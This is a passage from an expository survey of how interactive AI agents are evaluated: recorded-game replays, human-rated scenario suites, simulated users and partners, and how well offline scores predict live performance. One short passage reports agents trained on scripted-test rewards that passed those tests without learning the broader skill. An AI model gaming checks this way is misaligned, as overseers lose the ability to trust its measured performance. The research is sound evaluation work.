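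Even replaying the human follower's own actions did not produce a perfect score. In some recorded games, the follower's turn ended before all ten steps had been used, but the test always allows ten. The replayed follower then gets out of sync with the replayed leader, and the pair misses some sets.

### Training on recovery

A model trained by behaviour cloning on these games learns to follow an instruction only from where the human stood. Suhr and colleagues therefore added examples that start from the model's own mistakes. During training, they ran the model on each instruction, and if it finished with the right cards but in the wrong place or facing the wrong way, they used that position and direction as a new starting point for the next instruction. A program then worked out the shortest route to the next card the human had collected, and the model trained on this route followed by the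 rest of the human's actions.

The recovery examples raised the cascaded score for points from 16.5% to 18.1%, but improved neither the share of instructions followed nor the single-instruction scores. The gain is modest for three training runs, whose scores had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, but it appears in a measure that recovery should affect. It also depended on an extra training signal that taught the model to recognise when it had to make moves the instruction didn't mention; without that signal, the score was 16.7%.

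Suhr and colleagues made no such examples for wrong cards, because the recordings don't contain the leader's reaction. A follower that selects the wrong card could deselect it at once or wait for a correction, and the better choice depends on what the leader does next.

On the test set, the full model had a cascaded score for points of 17.9%, compared with 6.5% for the baseline.

### The same follower with live leaders

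The team then had online workers play as leaders in 109 games with the automated follower and 105 with human followers. The workers knew they might get either kind of partner, but not which kind they had. Pairs with the automated follower averaged 6.2 points, with a best score of 14. Human pairs averaged 12.7, with a best score of 20.

| Average points per game, 2019 | Automated follower | Human follower | Ratio |
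|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test games, run from the start | 0.62 | 6.66 | 9% |
| Live games | 6.2 | 12.7 | 49% |

The follower scored less than a tenth as much as the human's recorded actions when the leader was replayed, and about half the human level when the leader was live. This is not a controlled comparison, since the people and maps differed and a successful live game earns extra turns. But the most likely reason the follower did better with live leaders is that they can respond to a mistake and plan the next set around it.

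Leaders also adapted their wording. Their instructions averaged 8.5 tokens (words and punctuation marks) with the automated follower and 12.3 with a person. They used 578 different words with it and 1,037 with people, although lower-scoring games are usually shorter and leave less room for variety. At least one worker noticed that the follower could see the whole map and began naming cards without giving directions. Leaders said they could easily tell when their partner was automated and that working with it was frustrating.

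The 6.2 points are therefore the pair's joint result and partly reflect the leader's extra effort. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, measured how the work was divided while a newer follower improved over eleven rounds of live games. Leaders' steps per set fell from 10.0 to 8.9, while the follower's rose from 14.8 to 15.3. Leaders had evidently been doing some of the follower's work and did less of it as they came to rely on the follower more.

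The 2019 study did not test whether differences between models on the recordings carried over to live play, because only the version with the best cascaded score for points was paired with people. The baseline's score was about a third as high, but a patient leader might have made up some of the difference in live play.

*CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023) rebuilt the game and ran a similar live comparison. Its follower, trained by behaviour cloning on 185 human games, averaged 3.15 points in 188 live games, while human pairs averaged 6.69 in 187 games over the same period. The scores aren't comparable with those from 2019 because the game had changed, but the follower again reached about half the human level. Leaders again wrote shorter instructions to it. It also made more mistakes, deselecting a card in 16.5% of its card moves, compared with 8.7% for human followers.

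### Leaders ask for more as they gain experience

The recorded instructions also depend on how experienced the players were. In *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) sorted 795 of the training games, played between January and April 2019, by date and divided them into ten equal groups. They left out games by inexperienced players who joined after the community had settled.

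| Average | First tenth of games | Last tenth of games |
|---|---|---|
| Points per game | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Tokens per instruction | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Instructions per card selected or deselected | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Follower's steps beyond the shortest route, per instruction | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Earlier research had mostly found the opposite trend in instruction length. It used reference games, in which one person describes an item and another picks it out of a group. Players' descriptions in these games get shorter as they agree on names for things. A CerealBar instruction can contain several tasks, so leaders asked for more at once as their partners became more skilled. The players were paired at random, so the change happened across a community rather than within fixed pairs.

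This makes a score on a fixed set of recordings harder to interpret. The first and last groups of games place quite different demands on a follower, so the score depends partly on the mix of early and late games. Partners of a follower as good as a person would also write longer and more demanding instructions than those in the early games, while partners of a weak follower write simpler instructions than most in the recordings.

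As Suhr and Artzi's automated follower improved, the share of leaders' instructions that mentioned several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the share that mentioned exactly one rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. Average length stayed at about 8.6 tokens. Suhr and Artzi suggest that leaders avoided asking for more at once because a mistake partway through could spoil the rest. A test built from human games contains more of the instructions these leaders had learned to avoid.

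### Learning from live games

Suhr and Artzi's follower began with behaviour cloning on 8,790 instructions from the 2019 games. Unlike the 2019 model, it saw only what a human follower would see. During live games, leaders pressed one button to approve of what it was doing and another to disapprove. After each round, the researchers retrained it on the human games and all the feedback collected so far. For an action a, training moves the model's parameters in the direction of

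c × r × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the model gives to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that raises it. The reward r is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. Disapproval reverses the direction and so makes the action less likely. For actions from the human games, r and c are both 1, so the update is ordinary behaviour cloning. For live actions, c is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the follower took it, capped at 1. As a disapproved action becomes less likely, c shrinks, which keeps old disapproval from dominating the training.

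This feedback covers situations that arise from the follower's own mistakes and seldom occur in the human games. It was also about as useful as more recordings. In a separate experiment, a follower trained partly on feedback performed as well as one trained only on human games, with less than half as many of those games.

Over the eleven rounds, the share of instructions that online workers judged correct rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points per game. To find out how much of this came from the leaders, Suhr and Artzi had people play with the first and last versions over the same period, without knowing which they had. The share judged correct was now 70.4% for the first version and 83.6% for the last, so most of the improvement came from the follower. The researchers attribute the first version's gain of 3.7 percentage points to leaders adapting, but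 it could be chance, since the new figure is based on 400 judged instructions.

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) had already reversed the roles, so that the system led and people followed. The system planned which cards the person should collect, wrote an instruction, and learned from what the person did. Over 14 rounds, the share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 10.4 points. When the team brought back the first version at the end, people carried out 45.1% of its instructions as planned, so these followers had not noticeably adapted to it. Followers have less opportunity to adapt than leaders because they cannot choose easier tasks.

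Kojima and colleagues found that BLEU and a newer measure based on word embeddings, calculated on a fixed set of human instructions, were unreliable for judging the system, and did not use them even to decide when to stop training. The live measure could also give the system credit for incomplete instructions, because people may make up for missing details by exploring, as Kojima and colleagues suggest. Among the failed instructions they examined, the share that left out necessary details rose from 8% in the first round to 26% in the last.

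Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) later extended this approach beyond CerealBar in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They trained a language model using signals that people give without pressing a button, such as rephrasing a request or expressing frustration.

### The same followers on the old recordings

Suhr and Artzi also tested the follower from each round on the development set from 2019, so the offline and live results can be compared. The offline score for an instruction is 0 if the follower's cards differ from the human's. Otherwise it is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between where the two stopped. A follower that collects the right cards but stops one step away from the human scores 0.5.

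| Measure, multiplied by 100 (2022) | First version | After learning from live games |
|---|---|---|
| Offline score on recordings | 39.7 | 46.4 (best round) |
| Live accuracy, both versions tested over the same period | 70.4 | 83.6 (last round) |

Both measures favour the follower that learned from live games. Its higher score on the recorded games is good evidence that it learned something general, since all the added training data came from games with the automated follower. But the offline score rose by less than seven points, while the share of live instructions it got wrong fell from 29.6% to 16.4%. Someone who saw only the offline score could easily have missed how much better the follower had become for its users.

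These gains can't be compared exactly because the two scales differ. The offline score also penalises harmless differences in where the follower stops, and it uses instructions written for people. The comparison covers only successive versions of one follower, so it doesn't show how reliably recordings would rank followers with different designs.

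## Replaying a human scene and letting the agent finish it

The CerealBar studies compared recorded and live scores for only a few versions of one follower. By 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had trained enough agents, apparently about 20, to check whether offline tests ranked them the same way as live human evaluation did. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also introduced an offline test, the Standardised Test Suite, in which people judge how an agent finishes a recorded scene.

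### Setters and solvers in the Playhouse

The Playhouse has a different arrangement of rooms, toys and furniture in each session. The setter, who gives the instructions, and the solver each control a robot that can move around, pick things up and send messages. A prompt tells the setter roughly what to ask for, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", and the setter looks around before turning it into a specific request. Some requests are questions, as when one setter asked whether there was a blue duck in any room without furniture.

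The recordings in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* include 275,676 five-minute training sessions, each with about four requests. The team used them to train a solver called MIA, mostly by behaviour cloning. When people played as setters with MIA in 2021, they judged it successful in over 70% of interactions, which was about 75% of the human solvers' success rate.

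Programs can't easily score this kind of session. One setter told the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock, "or somewhere near it". A program would need an exact distance for "near", but a person watching can decide whether the result is good enough.

### From a recording to a scenario

The suite has 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories. Each agent goes through the same steps:

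1. The simulator recreates the home from a recorded session and replays the opening.
2. During the replay, the agent sees what the human solver saw, and the software forces it to take the human's actions.
3. After the setter has made a request, the agent takes control at a point the researchers have fixed in advance.
4. The researchers record ten continuations, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random.
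5. Human raters watch the continuations and mark each one as a success or a failure.

The agent's score is the share of its 1,600 continuations that the raters mark as successful.

Suppose a human solver has carried a red ball into the bedroom, and the setter now says "bring it back". The replayed context shows the agent what "it" is and where the ball came from. The agent can then take any route and put the ball down anywhere the rater accepts. A mistake the human solver made after the handover has no effect on the score, whereas in TEACh an agent could fail because the human had left a coffee machine on.

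The ten continuations reduce the effect of luck within a scenario, but they can't make up for a narrow choice of scenarios. If an agent's success rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its overall score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, however many continuations the team recorded.

### Which offline test best predicted live results?

The team compared three offline measures with live human evaluation of the same agents. The first was the log probability an agent assigned to the human solver's recorded actions. The second was a set of scripted tests, in which a program gives a simple instruction and checks the result. The third was the Standardised Test Suite.

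| Offline measure (2022) | Rank correlation with live evaluation | Typical difference in rank, for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of human actions | 0.46 | 6.0 places |
| Scripted tests | 0.64 | 4.9 places |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 3.6 places |

The last column translates the correlations into places using Spearman's formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The table gives the root mean square of d, which would be about 8.2 places for a random ranking.

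All three measures therefore predict live performance to some degree, but log probability, which scores agreement with the recorded human, predicts it least well. Someone using it to choose between two similar agents would often pick the one that people found worse.

### Why log probability does poorly

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to raise the probability *p* of each action the human took, and log probability measures this. But most of these actions are "do nothing". In the 2021 recordings, people were idle 69% of the time on average. A request took about 39 seconds, so an agent that chooses its movements 15 times a second makes nearly 600 choices per request. The grasp that determines whether it picks up the right object counts no more than any other choice.

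Suppose a request takes 600 steps, and one of them is the decisive grasp. Two invented agents differ as follows, with the penalty being the sum of −ln *p*:

| Agent | Probability of each of the 599 other actions | Probability of the grasp | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 35.3 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 37.2 |

Agent A scores higher because it is slightly better at predicting when the human stood still or kept walking, even though Agent B is much more likely to pick up the object.

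Like a Minecraft item, log probability also tests each action from the human's position, so the agent's own mistakes never carry forward.

The team had already found that agents that predict human actions better can get worse ratings from people. In 2021, it tried stopping training when an agent best predicted unseen human actions, but people always rated these agents worse than ones trained for longer. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports an even clearer example with four solvers. Two trained only on recordings. The other two also practised in simulated sessions, where a second network rewarded them for behaviour it could not distinguish from a human's. This practice made them worse at predicting recorded actions, but human raters judged them successful 57% and 47% of the time, compared with 37% and 20% for the two without it.

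In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), DeepMind researchers found the same weakness in commercial video games, where log probability correlated at most weakly with performance beyond the most basic skills.

### Scripted tests and their answer keys

The scripted tests avoid some of these problems because the agent acts for itself and a program checks the outcome. The tasks include putting one named object near another, lifting an object, counting things and naming a colour.

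These tests depend on researchers anticipating every acceptable answer. An agent might say "cyan" or "sky blue" when the program accepts only "blue". The team found that correcting how the counting task was marked could change a score by up to 30%.

An agent can also learn to pass the tests without learning the wider skill. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained agents directly on the rewards from six scripted tasks. These agents did well on the tasks but scored poorly when people judged them on scenarios from real sessions, probably because they couldn't handle the variety of requests.

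### The cost of judging and the effect of mistakes

The live evaluation used about 2,200 episodes per agent, which would be 183 hours of play at five minutes each. The suite took less than a sixth of the human time, partly because raters don't have to play and can skip through a recording. It still needs human raters for every new agent, unlike log probability and scripted tests.

Raters also make mistakes. The team measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of successes they recognise and the share of failures they recognise. It was close to 90%, where guessing would give 50%. If raters are equally accurate for every agent, the measured difference between two agents is

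measured difference = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × true difference

With 90% scoring accuracy, a true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 8. Errors like these narrow the gap but don't change how the agents rank when there are enough continuations.

A score of 100% is therefore not a realistic target. Average human players scored about 73%. If raters misjudged successes and failures equally often, a perfect player would score 90%, and a score of 73% would correspond to a true success rate of about 79%. An agent that matched the average person on the suite could therefore fail about one request in five.

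Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, tried to replace the raters. They trained Flamingo, a model that processes images and text, on 546,887 recordings from the suite and from human sessions, with people's judgements as the answers. They compared it with a smaller model built specifically for the suite:

| Balanced accuracy (2023) | New recordings | New agents, known tasks | New agents, new tasks |
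|---|---|---|---|
| Model built for the suite | 80.6% | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Flamingo, 3 billion parameters | 83.4% | 85.0% | 59.3% |

Human raters reached about 88%. Flamingo came close on familiar tasks, so it could have saved much of the labour of testing new agents on an unchanged suite. It was not much better than guessing on new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training data had only arcs and triangles. By the formula above, a true gap of 10 points would then appear as less than 2. Flamingo is several generations old, and newer models would probably do better.

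### How strong is the correlation?

The 0.81 comes from few agents, and with 20 of them the 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.92. The intervals for scripted tests (0.28 to 0.84) and log probability (0.02 to 0.75) overlap with it. Because all three measures cover the same agents, the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest. It is also plausible, for the reasons given earlier, that the suite ranks above log probability, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

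The agents also came from one team and one family. They had learned from the same kind of recordings, so many of their failures were probably similar. A suite that ranks these agents accurately might be less accurate for a planner like FILM or a general-purpose language model, which would fail in different ways.

Researchers can also raise the correlation by keeping only the scenarios that give the same ranking of agents as live players do. With 160 scenarios and only 20 agents, some scenarios would match the live ranking by chance. The fair check is to choose scenarios using one group of agents and calculate the correlation on another.

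### The setter stops responding

After the handover, the setter does nothing, so the agent gets no answer if it asks "the white or the red one?" and no correction if it picks up the wrong object. This excludes two-way dialogue and much of the help that the weaker CerealBar follower got from live leaders, who could adapt to its mistakes.

The team's 2020 test instead replayed the human setter's movements and messages for the whole episode while the agent acted freely as the solver. The replayed setter could therefore get in the way or knock something over. The team excluded requests to hand the setter an object or to do two things in a row, because both needed the setter to respond. In the suite, the setter stands still once the agent takes over, so it can't disrupt the scene or take an object from the agent.

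For the requests that remained in 2020, replay and live play gave similar results. Raters judged the best agent successful in 57.0% of replayed episodes and 59.0% of live ones, and four agents ranked in the same order in both. The team suggested that live setters may have helped slightly by staying out of the agent's way. The gap between replayed and live games was far larger in CerealBar, where a mistake could spoil the rest of the game. A Playhouse episode in 2020 had only one request and lasted at most two minutes, so a live setter had little to repair.

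Evaluators could in principle split a longer dialogue into single-request scenarios. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* discusses this idea but expresses doubt that it would be enough. One difficulty is that each scenario would start from the recorded solver's history, as in CerealBar's single-instruction test, so an agent could do well on every scenario without being able to complete the whole dialogue.

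### Harder scenarios from sessions with agents

The reinforcement learning study of late 2022 used a new suite of 162 scenarios, drawn at random from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The solver in the replayed openings was therefore an agent. The requests include "Build a tower with white objects in the living room" and a question about the colour of the chest near the setter, which the agent can answer only if the replay puts the setter in the right place.

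The team used these scenarios to compare agents trained by behaviour cloning with agents that also learned from human feedback. People watched recorded sessions and marked moments of progress or error, and a model trained on these marks supplied the rewards. The extra training raised the agents' scores both on the suite and in live sessions, where the improved agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, about 93% of the human rate. This agreement between the suite and the live sessions is evidence that the suite is also useful for agents trained partly in a different way from the original group.

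In another experiment in the same study, the team trained one solver with replayed human setters and another with a model that imitated setters. People rated the two solvers about equally in live play, and the solvers scored about the same on the original, easier scenarios. On the harder scenarios, the solver trained with the imitation model did significantly worse.

The harder suite may have detected a real weakness that seldom mattered in ordinary sessions. If so, it was more informative than the live evaluation for anyone who expects difficult requests, even though it ranked the two agents differently. Selecting scenarios only for their agreement with live scores could remove the ones that reveal such weaknesses. The correlation also depends on what the live players ask for, so a suite with a high correlation may still miss requests that other users would make.

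### Later tests

DeepMind's later work on video games, from 2024, keeps the fixed starting point and the human raters but replaces the replayed conversation with written instructions. Each test started from a saved game state, and about five experienced players judged each video. It was hard to restore exactly the same state every time in commercial games. The judges were also stricter than many users would be, because they failed an agent if it did something irrelevant before completing the task.

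*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) still uses the Playhouse, but scores the agent automatically from the simulator's state. For some tasks in its test suite, the agent gets a new instruction only after completing the previous one, and it must complete all of them to succeed. This deals with one weakness of separate scenarios, because the agent continues from the results of its own actions. But the instructions are fixed in advance, so no one rephrases a request or helps after a mistake. SIMA 2 can ask clarifying questions, but its main scores measure whether it completes tasks.

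SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of human players. However, the human players scored higher without time limits. Some tasks had a three-second limit, and people often ran out of time because of slow connections or a moment's inattention.

Researchers have also automated the search for scenarios. *TraceDance* (2026) builds test cases from logs of agents in real use. Two annotators checked 100 sampled cases, and both confirmed that the log showed the intended behaviour in 84 of them. On those 84, a panel of automated judges agreed with people on pass or fail 81% of the time, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. The panel tended to give higher scores than people did.

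Other tests replace the passive setter with one that responds. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a simulated resident reacts to a household robot with responses the researchers wrote in advance. If none fits, the program generates one or the resident stays silent. An automated judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of the sampled scoring criteria. *HODAgent* (2026) fixes the scene and goals but has a simulated user talk to the robot throughout. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) restarts real work sessions from the user's first message and has a model play the user from there.

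## Continuing the dialogue with a simulated partner

A second model can play a partner who would otherwise be passive, such as the setter in the Playhouse suite. The test still needs no live participants and can start from a human conversation. But the score depends on both models, and the simulated partner may not behave as a person would.

### Finishing conversations that people began

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with conversations that end in a joint decision. They designed three tasks:

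| Task | Who knows what | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Two conference organisers each see some of the scores for how well eight reviewers suit eight papers | One reviewer for each paper |
| Planning | The user knows their own preferences; the assistant has a database of places in a city | Three places to visit |
| Mediation | The assistant sees two users' flight options and work calendars; only the users know their private plans and which events matter most | One flight for each user |

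A program generates every game and can calculate the value of any decision, so the humans' own choice is not the answer key. In Planning and Mediation, the score is

score = (value of the decision − value of the worst) / (value of the best − value of the worst)

If the best itinerary is worth 40 points to the user, the worst −20 and the chosen one 28, the score is (28 + 20)/(40 + 20), or 0.8. A model can therefore choose a different itinerary from the one the humans chose and still score 1.

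Human pairs produced 409 dialogues, averaging 13 messages each. They scored about 0.9 in Assignment and Planning and close to 1 in Mediation.

In Lin and colleagues' prompted self-play, a model reads the first 50% or 75% of a human dialogue and then plays all the roles until the end. In a third version, it reads everything except the final proposal and has to make that proposal immediately. This version needs no simulated partner, so it tests only whether the model can turn a finished discussion into a good decision.

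The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 now many generations old. A longer human opening helped it only in Planning, and even there it scored well below the human pairs when it had only the final proposal left to make. In Assignment, it failed however long the opening was, because it could not combine the scores the people had discussed into a good set of matches. In Mediation, it did much better than a random proposal at every length. A low score in prompted self-play can therefore come from poor calculation, even if the model understood the conversation.

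Thirteen people also completed 77 dialogues with GPT-3 as the assistant. These dialogues were longer than those between two people and ended in worse decisions. Full self-play, in which GPT-3 played every role from the start, produced the longest dialogues and the lowest scores of the three. Lin and colleagues suggest that people partly made up for the model's failures by volunteering information and keeping the discussion on track, which a copy of the same model did less. CerealBar leaders adapted to a weak follower in much the same way.

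The effect of the human opening is harder to separate from other differences. In prompted self-play, the model was instructed to make its final proposal when the dialogue was about as long as the original. Full self-play had no such limit, so the two tests differ in more than the length of the human opening.

### GuessWhich: a better pair of bots

Testing with an artificial partner can also overstate how well an agent works with people. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* with GuessWhich, a game about a secret picture. The questioner reads a short description of the picture, asks nine questions about it, and then picks images from a pool until they find the right one. An agent called ALICE sees the picture and answers the questions.

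One version of ALICE had learned only to imitate people's answers in recorded conversations. The other had also practised with an artificial questioner, using reinforcement learning to improve both of them. In earlier tests, this practice had moved the correct image from about 1,000th to about 500th in the questioner's ranking of roughly 10,000 images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then had online workers play 280 games with each version. The table gives the average number of guesses, so lower is better:

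| Questioner (2017) | ALICE, imitation only | ALICE, after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot, after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People did no better with the practised ALICE than with the other version (p = 0.44), and they rated the two about equally. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a bot's improvement with other bots does not seem to predict improvement with people.

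Their own results support the narrower conclusion that most of the pair's earlier improvement probably came from the questioner, which is the part that people replaced. With the same artificial questioner, changing ALICE made a difference of at most 0.3 guesses, while changing the questioner saved between 0.6 and 0.9. The pair's score alone could not show which member was responsible.

The human games were also too few to rule out a small benefit. Given the published margins of error, the practised ALICE could have saved people up to about 0.4 guesses, more than it saved either bot. People playing with ALICE did only about 25% better than random guessing, so its answers may have helped too little for the two versions to differ much.

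### Simulated customers

Many tests of customer-service agents now use simulated users. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks the final state of the database. These conversations do not start from recorded human dialogue, but two studies from 2026 had people play the customer in the same tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they usually tried another approach without complaining. They were easier to serve than people, so agents succeeded more often with them.

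Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. Better general-purpose models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored only 47 to 67, though most were small.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A comparison of two agents could easily give the wrong result if each were tested with a different simulated customer.

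The study also tested the agent with people on 18 tasks, chosen by how often it had succeeded with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance may explain part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. There were also only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

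Results with simulated customers matched those with real people more closely for one dialect than for another. Averaged over the difficulty levels, success rates with simulated customers differed by 11.7 percentage points from those with speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points from those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several simulated users, although the models simulating them could still share the same bias.

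### InteractiveWorld: simulated people who follow instructions

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) reported a closer match between simulated and real people. The model under test gives the instructions, acting as an assistant in smart glasses that sees what the wearer sees. Another model plays the wearer and turns the instructions into actions in a simulated building. The 120 tasks include clearing up a laboratory, cooking for guests with allergies and finding lost objects. A program checks the final state.

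With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the wearer, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, and none of the other 11 assistants exceeded 33.3%. To see how much the wearer mattered, Wang and colleagues tested four assistants on 36 tasks with four simulated wearers and three real participants, who controlled the wearer in the simulator. The table shows the number of tasks completed:

| Assistant (2026) | Four simulated wearers | Gemini 3.1 Pro as wearer | Three people | Average for people |
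|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13–15 | 13 | 15, 16, 15 | 15.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 8–9 | 9 | 10, 11, 9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8–11 | 10 | 8, 11, 9 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5–8 | 7 | 8, 8, 7 | 7.7 |

Changing the simulated wearer moved each assistant's result by at most three tasks. Fable 5.1 always came first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was always last or tied for last. But the order of the middle two changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Muse Spark when Gemini played the wearer, and slightly worse on average when people did.

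Three tasks out of 36 is 8.3 percentage points, almost as large as the 8.9-point change that Seshadri and colleagues treated as a warning. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to. In InteractiveWorld, the best assistant led by enough to stay first whoever played the wearer, but the others scored too close together to rank reliably. With so few tasks, some of the variation is probably also due to chance.

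For Fable 5.1, Wang and colleagues checked whether the same tasks succeeded when Gemini played the wearer as when a person did. Outcomes with Gemini matched those with a person on 84.3% of tasks on average, while outcomes with two different people matched on 85.2%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.67 for the first comparison and 0.70 for the second. On this measure, replacing a participant with Gemini changed outcomes little more than replacing them with another participant.

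The simulated wearer is prompted to follow the assistant's guidance and not to pursue its own goals. It can ask about an unclear instruction, but it must not work out the answer, decide where to search or repair a bad plan. These rules make success depend on the assistant, and the simulated wearer completed no tasks without help. In tasks about preventing mistakes, it carries out a preset plan until the assistant interrupts.

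The participants' role was also to carry out instructions, so the results support simulating a person in that role, but not a user who ignores advice, changes their mind or finds the lost object without help. Lin and colleagues' participants, for example, did much more than follow instructions. Wang and colleagues plan to simulate people with different personalities and levels of skill.

### The same tasks with and without a partner

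Wang and colleagues also made an offline version of the 120 tasks. They stopped each first-person recording just before the assistant had to respond and asked one question, such as where an object was or what the wearer should do next. A language model compared the answer with a reference answer. These are the 2026 results for the eight models that took both tests:

| Model | Offline, all tasks | Interactive, all tasks | Offline, prevention | Interactive, prevention |
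|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 75% | 50% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 75% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 75% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 65% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 45% | 35% |

Lower scores in the interactive test are unsurprising, since giving one good answer is easier than completing a whole task. The models rank fairly similarly on the two tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.78, but some ranks differ widely. For example, Claude Opus 5 was fifth in the offline test and second in the interactive one.

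The question in the offline version of the prevention tasks is whether the wearer should be stopped, which suggests that something may be wrong. In the interactive version, the assistant has to notice the problem and speak up in time without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the offline items correctly but prevented the mistake in only 15% of the interactive tasks.

### Situations that a log does not contain

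A simulated partner can also create situations that might never occur in a recording. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tested characters in a game about a family of five against 32 criteria, such as whether a character responds sensibly to an insult or brings the coffee it agreed to fetch. Two automated judges worked from finished logs of simulated characters rather than people. A third joined the game as a family member and could insult a character or ask it for coffee.

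All three judges used GPT-5.4 mini and could answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence":

| Judge (2026) | Reached a verdict | Agreement with human labels | Passes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log once | 56% | 0.33 | 64% | 8% |
| Searched the log | 54% | 0.40 | 51% | 32% |
| Took part in the game | 92% | 0.70 | 82% | 60% |

The two judges that read logs lacked the evidence to reach a verdict in nearly half the cases. The difference between them and the participating judge was largest for conflict, where they reached a verdict about a fifth of the time and the participating judge always did. Ordinary sessions seldom contained an insult or a broken promise.

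Agreement is the share of human labels that a judge matched, and "insufficient evidence" counts as a mismatch. When the judge that searched the log reached a verdict, it was right roughly three quarters of the time, about as often as the participating judge. Its main disadvantage was therefore missing evidence. The judge that read the log once also recognised very few failures.

The participating judge still missed 40% of failures, and its agreement on questions about memory was only 0.33. It can also reveal the answer, for example by reminding a character of the event it is supposed to remember. Ryu and colleagues added a check to reject such prompts. Because the judge chooses its actions during the game, two characters may face different tests, a problem that recordings were meant to solve.

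### Updating the recording

When only one person is acting, researchers can update the recording without simulating a conversation. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that suggests a user's next edits. The benchmark has one user and no dialogue, and its 52 sequences were reconstructed from finished spreadsheets and edited by annotators. When the simulated user accepts a suggestion, a program removes the edits that the suggestion completed from the remaining sequence and adds any needed to undo its mistakes. If three edits remain and the system gets two right but colours the wrong cell, the user still has to clear that cell and colour the right one, so the suggestion saves one edit. GPT-5 saved 22.3% of the user's actions when the user accepted only suggestions that reduced the remaining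 work, but added 19.2% to the work when the user accepted everything. The 22.3% saving is probably optimistic for a real user, because the program has access to the rest of the sequence and can calculate exactly which suggestions will help.

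## What the cases share, and why a match score can mislead

The tests covered so far turn recordings into items in different ways. This table compares ten of them.

| Test | Cut at | Input | Items removed | Answer key | Split | Partner after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, Builder (revised) | Each stretch of building | Game so far, structure, Builder's position | Unclear instructions, wrong structures | Human's net block moves | By target structure | No reply |
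| Minecraft, Architect | Each Architect message | Dialogue, structure, target | – | Human's wording, or raters' judgement | By target structure | No reply |
| ALMANAC | Each action by either player | History, map, questionnaire | – | Human's type of action and message; correct route | By session | No reply |
| LIGHT | Each line, action or emote | Scene and earlier turns | – | Human's choice from a list | Familiar and new locations | No reply |
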